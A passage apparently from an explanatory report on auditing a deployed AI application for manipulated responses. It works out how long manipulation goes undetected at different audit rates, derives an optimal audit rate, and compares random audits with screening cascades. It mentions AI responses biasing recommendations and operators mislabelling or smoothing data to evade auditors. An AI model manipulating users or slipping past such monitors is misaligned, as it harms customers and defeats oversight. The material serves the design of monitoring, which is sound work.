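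The company in that test also supplies the values that guide the auditor, and could smooth them to look normal. Similarly, a shop that labels its own responses by topic could label a biased recommendation as small talk, so the auditor should assign the topics independently. As in *ReplayAudit*, the records should also be sealed before anyone knows which ones will be randomly selected.

### The cost of finding out late

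Manipulation does harm until someone stops it. If the operator audits a share s of responses, the average number of manipulated responses sent out, up to and including the first one detected, is

1 / (s × d)

If an audit detects 95% of the manipulated responses it checks, the first detection takes an average of about 105 manipulated responses when 1% of responses are audited, and about 11 when 10% are. At 100 manipulated responses a day, the average wait is 25 hours at the 1% rate and two and a half hours at the 10% rate. If the alarm then waits overnight for a reviewer, the application produces dozens more manipulated responses.

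Including this harm gives a rough way to choose the audit rate. Let K be the daily cost of auditing everything, λ the number of manipulation campaigns expected per day, and L the harm from one manipulated response. The total daily cost is then

K × s + λL / (s × d)

and it is lowest when

s = √(λL / (K × d))

In the example, K is about $50,200. If the operator expects one campaign a year and a biased response costs a customer $1, the best audit rate is about 0.024%, or 240 responses a day. The first detection would take about six weeks on average, and customers would lose roughly $4,400 by then. If each biased response instead does $10,000 of harm, as bad mortgage advice might, the best rate is 2.4%. Because the best rate grows with the square root of the harm, 10,000 times the harm justifies only 100 times as much auditing, and a fourfold error in estimating the harm only doubles or halves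 the rate.

At $10,000 of harm per response, the random audit and the remaining harm together cost about $2,400 a day, while the cascade costs about $1,200. The cascade becomes cheaper at about $2,500 of harm per response, or higher if the later stage loses as many real alarms as Canale's did. These sums leave out harm that has no obvious price, such as a changed vote.

The cascade can also run before the customer sees the response. In the tests by Kisielewicz and colleagues, two fast commercial screening models typically answered in 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. Canale's language model took 0.9 to 6 seconds per alert, but only the 1% of responses that the screen flagged would have to wait for it. That delay is easy to justify for a payment or medical advice, but a shop comparing fruit could show the response at once and audit it later.
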